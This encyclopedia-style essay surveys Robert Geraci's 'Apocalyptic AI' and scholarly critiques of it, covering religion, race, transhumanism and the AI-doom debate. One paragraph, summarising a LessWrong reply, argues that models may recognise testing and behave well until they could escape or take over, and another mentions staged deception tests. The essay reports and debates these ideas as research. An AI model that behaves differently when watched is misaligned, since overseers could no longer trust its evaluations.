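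Other writers rely on the long list of predicted disasters that never came. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists examples from nuclear war through overpopulation to global warming. Its writer suspects that people want technological apocalypses more often than technology produces them, but grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a magazine review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Watkins (2025) discusses Yudkowsky's warnings in terms of an obsession with death and fear of a "techno-deity". Even if this describes Yudkowsky accurately, someone with no unusual fear of death could make the same argument, and it would be just as strong or weak.

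Some criticisms lose nothing if the word "religious" is deleted. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the investor Marc Andreessen's reasoning as a series of premises, including that untestable claims are religious speculation and that AI doom is untestable. His objection is that the claim can't be tested, and calling it religious adds nothing to that. Andreessen also sees a contradiction in a machine that is clever enough to destroy the world but follows its instructions blindly. People who fear AI reply that ability and purpose are separate, so a very capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal very well.

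The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made both kinds of argument in a 2016 talk, which Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recently brought to new readers. He called fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0", but he also argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. If he is right about intelligence, the fear is less justified whether or not it is a religion. He also called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment", a criticism that was fairer in 2016. Researchers now put AI models in staged situations to test whether they will deceive or harm people, though they disagree about what the results mean.

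In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who work at the AI company Mechanize, use the religious label more carefully. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares's method is closer to theology than to science, by which they mean that it is untestable. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, because that belief is testable, though false. They also say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares simply by calling them religious leaders.

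Most of the essay by Barnett and colleagues is about machines. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution, which gave humans desires that nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the artificial network, so its results should be easier to predict. They add that engineers have made successive AI models more obedient by finding and fixing faults. Their company's work depends on AI not being catastrophic, so a reader who discounts Yudkowsky because of his hopes and fears ought to discount them too, but their argument about training would still need an answer.

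*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply posted on the discussion site LessWrong, goes through the essay point by point and argues that today's models probably know when people are testing them. A model that doesn't believe it could escape or take over has little reason to try, so its good behavior now is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do. The reply makes sense, but it also illustrates the complaint about testing, because a theory that predicts good behavior until it is too late is very hard to disprove. Defenders of the theory could address the complaint by saying in advance what they expect weaker models to do when those models think nobody is watching.

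Defenders sometimes attack the origins of an argument as well. In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) defends the study of existential risk against Becker's book. He says that Becker can't consistently call superintelligent AI impossible and demand regulation to prevent it. But he also spends a good deal of the review on Becker's socialism, which has as little to do with whether superintelligence is possible as Yudkowsky's feelings about death. Ćirković himself thinks that much of the fear of AI borders on hysteria, because new forms of life have often flourished without wiping out the old ones. That is at least an argument about what might happen, although the extinctions of mammoths and dodos count against it.

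Some scholars of religion have objected to the use of their subject for debunking. In The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), Suzanne van Geuns criticizes the philosopher Émile Torres for treating "secular religion" as an accusation of fraud. She thinks scholars who set out to rescue dupes usually understand less as a result, and calls the label "not a gotcha but a guidepost". She thinks it should lead scholars to ask why people expect a new age and what they must treat as finished before it can begin. For example, she asks how AI companies came to present everything humans have written as raw material for a product they own, a question that would be worth asking even if all their forecasts came true.

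## Criticism from scholars and the book's place in the study of religion and AI

Theologians were writing about AI more than a decade before Geraci's book. Starting in 1998, Anne Foerst of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that people could benefit religiously from relationships with intelligent machines. In 2002, Anne Kull and Antje Jackelén asked what cyborgs and "techno sapiens" would mean for Christian ideas about human nature. Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian and computer scientist, wrote two essays that same year that were closer to Geraci's subject.

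Herzfeld's first essay compared AI research with the biblical teaching that God made humans in his own image. Theologians have disagreed about whether this image is reason, the job of ruling the earth for God, or the capacity for relationships. Herzfeld found a similar disagreement among AI researchers about what a machine would have to copy. Her second essay compared uploading with resurrection. Christians traditionally expect God to raise the whole person, body included, whereas people who hope for uploading expect engineers to save the mind and discard the body. As Geraci and Robinson summarize her view, digital technology might offer some of what religions promise, but its promoters were at odds with most Christian hopes.

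Herzfeld asked whether a Christian could share these hopes, while Geraci asked where they came from and what effects they have. The hopes can be un-Christian, as Herzfeld finds, and still come from Christianity, as Geraci argues, since many heresies came out of Christianity and contradicted it. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of Jewish thought, combined the two approaches. In 2012 she described transhumanism as a "secularist faith" that expects technology to save people, and in 2018 she called its vision of perfection misguided.

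### The 2019 symposium

In March 2019 *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, published four essays from a conference on AI and the apocalypse held in Bedford, England, in 2018. Geraci gave a keynote lecture at the conference and later co-wrote the introduction to the essays, so his critics were writing in a setting friendly to him.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies transhumanists and singularity groups online and in person, gave the other keynote. Geraci's definition of Apocalyptic AI describes a hope, but some of the people Singler studies expect machines to destroy humanity. She argues that both the hope and the despair come from anxiety. Eliezer Yudkowsky's career seems to fit this. Around 2000 he was working to "save everyone, heal the planet, solve all the problems of the world", a line quoted in *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism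 and Transhumanism* (Krüger, 2021). He later came to expect extinction, but he may simply have decided that intelligent machines would be harder to control than he had thought. Anxiety also seems too common to explain why these people imagine a sudden end of the present world, since most anxious people don't.

The theologian Victoria Lorrimar drew on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on having and using a body. Researchers who study metaphor trace expressions such as "grasping an idea" or "feeling close to a friend" to bodily experience. If abstract thought depends on this experience, a program copied from a brain alone may not be able to think as the person did. Prisco and Geraci had disagreed about whether uploaders value the body enough, but Lorrimar's argument is about whether a mind can work without one, so it would matter even if uploading had no religious history.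 Believers in uploading can reply that engineers would simulate the body too, though they would then have much more to copy. Lorrimar also thinks theologians should learn from research on embodied cognition because it may improve their accounts of human nature.

### Race, Islam and existential risk

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, wrote the essay most critical of Geraci. Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that scholars can't study religion properly without studying race. He starts with Geraci's statement that Apocalyptic AI reflects "our traditionally religious concerns" and asks whom "our" includes. Ali objects that Geraci described a hope that developed in Western Christian societies as if everyone shared it.

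*Apocalyptic AI* recommends studying texts together with gender, class and ethnicity, but it leaves most of that out. Ali found only two references to race in the works he consulted. The omission is easy to repair, since Geraci had contrasted American and Japanese robotics as early as 2006 and plainly didn't think the hopes he described were universal.

Ali also says that the movement is overwhelmingly white, male and Western, though he refers readers to other publications for the evidence. In their book review *Oliver Krüger, Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, Perez and van Rijn (2022) report that Krüger also finds mostly white men in the movement, and that he partly blames its links with eugenics and its naive belief that technology will make everyone equal.

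Geraci wrote that Apocalyptic AI seeks a body purified of its humanness. Ali replies that human bodies have skin, which people use to sort one another into races, and that Europeans associated themselves with reason and other peoples with the body. If so, ranking mind above body repeats an old ranking of peoples. Geraci later cited research by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal on how colonial-era Europeans attributed intelligence only to white men. But the idea that this history explains uploading is conjecture, since Moravec wanted to discard white bodies along with all the others, and Ali quotes nothing from Moravec or Kurzweil about race.

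Ali's argument about Islam could improve Geraci's history. Geraci mentions Islamic culture mainly as a source of ideas about alchemy and artificial people. Ali argues that Western Christians formed their identity partly by fighting Muslims, beginning with the Crusades, and that this shaped how they imagined the end of the world. His main example is Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian monk who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Joachim identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who captured Jerusalem in 1187, with the Antichrist, Christ's enemy in the last days. Christopher Columbus later shared Joachim's views and saw himself as chosen to help free Jerusalem.

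Ali takes these facts from published historical research, and Joachim would help fill the long gap between Revelation and science fiction in Geraci's account. It is much less certain that hostility to Islam lasted into modern robotics. Ali writes only that Joachim's role "seems to imply" a connection.

Ali uses the term "White Crisis" for periods when white people feel that others threaten their dominance, including the years of Brexit and Donald Trump's first election. He ends by suggesting that Apocalyptic AI and talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) are a strategy for preserving that dominance, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical". Europeans once treated themselves as human and other peoples as less than human. Ali argues that when this became hard to defend, white people could instead be cast as "transhuman" and everyone else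 as merely human.

This is the most speculative part of the essay. Ali's most concrete evidence is an article called "Earth's Guardians", from a 2017 issue of *Wired UK* about the end of the world, which pictured six people, all white Europeans. The photograph is evidence about who gets credit for protecting humanity, but not about why anyone fears AI. Ali says that racial anxiety contributes to transhumanism's urgency but is not its only cause. Researchers could test this claim by checking whether worry about AI grows when and where white people feel threatened. The worry isn't limited to white Westerners. Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, co-wrote a 2024 warning about extreme risks from AI. Even if a fear has suspect motives or religious origins, the danger may still be real.

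Geraci and Robinson called Ali's essay a "powerful remonstrance" and a "dramatic contribution" to their field. Geraci accepted the criticism that he had missed the history and politics of race and colonialism, and neither he nor Robinson defended him against it. They did not address Ali's boldest claim, that talk of existential risk protects white dominance.

Colonialism is a major theme of Geraci's 2024 article *Religion among Robots*. Geraci recounts David Chidester's research on southern Africa, where European settlers recognized that the Khoikhoi had a religion in peaceful times but called them savages without one when the settlers wanted Khoikhoi land. Geraci fears that people will treat intelligent machines in a similar way. The article partly answers Ali, who had complained that Geraci borrowed Chidester's definition of religion without asking how Europeans decided which people counted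 as human. However, it doesn't discuss Ali, and Geraci had already written about colonial science in 2018. He also applies the lesson to machines that may never exist, whereas Ali was writing about living people.

### Krüger's different history

Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, published the first German edition of his book on these ideas in 2004, six years before Geraci's. The English version, *Virtual Immortality*, appeared in 2021. In his 2021 article, Krüger says there is no question that the "Christian end of days" influenced the singularity's place in time. But he calls the comparison with the Christian apocalypse ambiguous.

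Krüger finds that in both Revelation and the story of the singularity, signs show that the end is near and new life follows death. But in Revelation God judges people by their conduct, while the singularity would make immortality available to everyone alive. Revelation also describes the New Jerusalem in detail, whereas the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularize the idea of the singularity, held that nobody can know what comes after it. This last difference is smaller than it seems, because Kurzweil describes intelligence filling the universe after the singularity.

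Krüger traces the idea of accelerating progress to the Enlightenment. Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian of Rome, described progress as "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity". Krüger also identifies sources in the American ideal of the frontier and in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a twentieth-century Jesuit who believed the universe was evolving toward union with God.

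Krüger's history of the singularity includes Christian sources as well as secular ones. Teilhard was a priest, and Krüger cites the scholar Ernst Benz, who found an expectation of acceleration in Christian beliefs about salvation. This mix weakens Geraci's more specific claim that the singularity descends from apocalyptic writing, because Kurzweil could have learned to expect accelerating progress from secular writers. Krüger's history does less to explain the two-stage future, which remains Geraci's best evidence.

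Krüger also separates two groups that Geraci puts together. He calls Moravec and Kurzweil "posthumanists", because they expect AI to replace humanity, and reserves "transhumanists" for people who want to improve themselves with drugs, diets and artificial body parts. By his account, the posthumanists took no notice of the transhumanist movement until the early 2000s. In the preface to the revised German edition, *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, Krüger (2019) recalls that nobody he talked to at a transhumanist congress in London in 2000 had heard of Kurzweil. This is only one person's memory of a single congress, but if the groups did merge that late, it would help explain why many transhumanists didn't recognize themselves in Geraci's description.

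An earlier article by Krüger, published under the spelling Krueger, bears on the dispute about dualism. *Gnosis in Cyberspace?* (Krueger 2005) rejects the common comparison between Moravec and the Gnostics, ancient religious groups who thought that an evil power had made the material world and trapped human minds in bodies. Moravec announces an age of mind, but the benefits he lists are greater wealth, storage capacity and computing speed. Krüger concludes that this is a utilitarian philosophy concerned with performance. The article predates Geraci's book and addresses a different comparison, but it supports Prisco's view that people can want better bodies without hating the ones they have.

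According to Perez and van Rijn, Krüger thinks calling posthumanism a religion is unhelpful because its members are too varied and it centers on technology. They find his argument convincing but don't think the label matters much. They are more interested in how the movement unsettles the usual boundary between religion and science, which Geraci had also questioned in 2008.

### Japan, India and the wish for immortality

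Research in science and technology studies has weakened Geraci's argument that Japanese Buddhism and Shinto explain why the Japanese welcomed robots. In a 2014 article in *Social Studies of Science*, Selma Šabanović examined how people in Japan built the idea of a national robot culture. Geraci cites this work in *Religion among Robots* and agrees that Japan became a "robot nation" through great effort by policymakers, scientists and industry. He still thinks that religion made the idea believable. But if officials and companies promoted both the robots and the religious explanation for them, the contrast between Japan and the United States is weaker evidence that religion caused the difference.

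After the book, Geraci did much of his research in India. This led to *Temples of Modernity* (2018), about religion and science in south India, and *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which compares India with the United States. He reports that Apocalyptic AI has spread abroad from America. This supports his claim about influence and shows that people don't need a Christian upbringing to find the ideas attractive. It doesn't affect the argument about their origins, because a belief can begin in one religious culture and spread to others, as yoga has.

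The 2024 article also includes an explanation that competes with Geraci's own, drawn from a theory that the sociologist Rodney Stark developed with William Sims Bainbridge, the National Science Foundation official. They argued that people want immortality, can't get it from one another, and so invented gods to supply it. Geraci adds that people who stop trusting the gods will look for another supplier, such as science. He admits the theory may be "wildly inaccurate" about how religion began, but thinks it explains the present very well. If it does, it strengthens the objection that fear of death alone could have produced the hope for uploading. Geraci would then need apocalyptic religion only to explain the details of the story, such as its sudden break in history.

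### Citing the book and agreeing with it

Scholars often cite Geraci's book without using its main argument. Tretter (2024), in *What Is the Afterlife Like for Robots?*, cites it once, in the introduction, on the place of virtual reality in modern debates about the last things. Tretter argues that Christians should expect some kind of afterlife for robots, because Paul and Augustine taught that all creation awaits completion. That argument doesn't depend on where Moravec got his ideas. Other work shares only a subject with Geraci's book. Isbrücker (2024), in *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, warns that attention to extreme hopes and fears about AI may hide larger facts, which doesn't depend on Geraci's history either.

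Agreement is easier to find in essays for a wider public. Berliner Gazette's *Artificial Revelations Between Enchantment and Enhancement* uses the book to argue that stories about the end of the world help create hype for the AI industry. Thelot borrows the phrase "fantastic paradise" from the 2008 article to sum up what Moravec and Kurzweil promise. Both essays go beyond Geraci's stated aim of describing the technology industry and use his work to criticize it.

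Singler has done more than most to turn the subject into a field of study. In 2024 she published a textbook, *Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, and edited *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and Artificial Intelligence* with Fraser Watts. Geraci and Stephen Kaplan wrote the companion's chapter on Hinduism. Geraci's inclusion shows that he has a secure place in the field, but not that other scholars accept his account of where uploading came from. Singler's research often concerns what people now say about AI. In one study she found that people who discuss online whether robots will have religion nearly always answer with a firm yes or no.

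Herzfeld and Geraci have also written about how people should live with intelligent machines, and they disagree. In *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023), Herzfeld builds on the Swiss theologian Karl Barth's view that humans are made for relationships with one another and with God. She concludes that AI systems are only tools, and considers what happens to people who use them as weapons or lovers. Geraci thinks that a machine equal to humans would want to take part in religion, and that this is how people would recognize it as an equal. He adds that religions that refuse such machines may die out, because people will leave a church that won't baptize a robot they consider family.

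In experiments that Geraci discusses, people found robot preachers less credible than human ones. He replies that we can learn little from today's robots about what later ones could be. A more serious problem with his proposed test is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of prayers and conversions, so a machine could ask to join a church because people in its training text did. Geraci recognizes a simpler version of this problem in Mindar, a robot at a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. He points out that programmers wrote the line in which Mindar describes itself as closer than humans to Buddhahood because it has no attachments.
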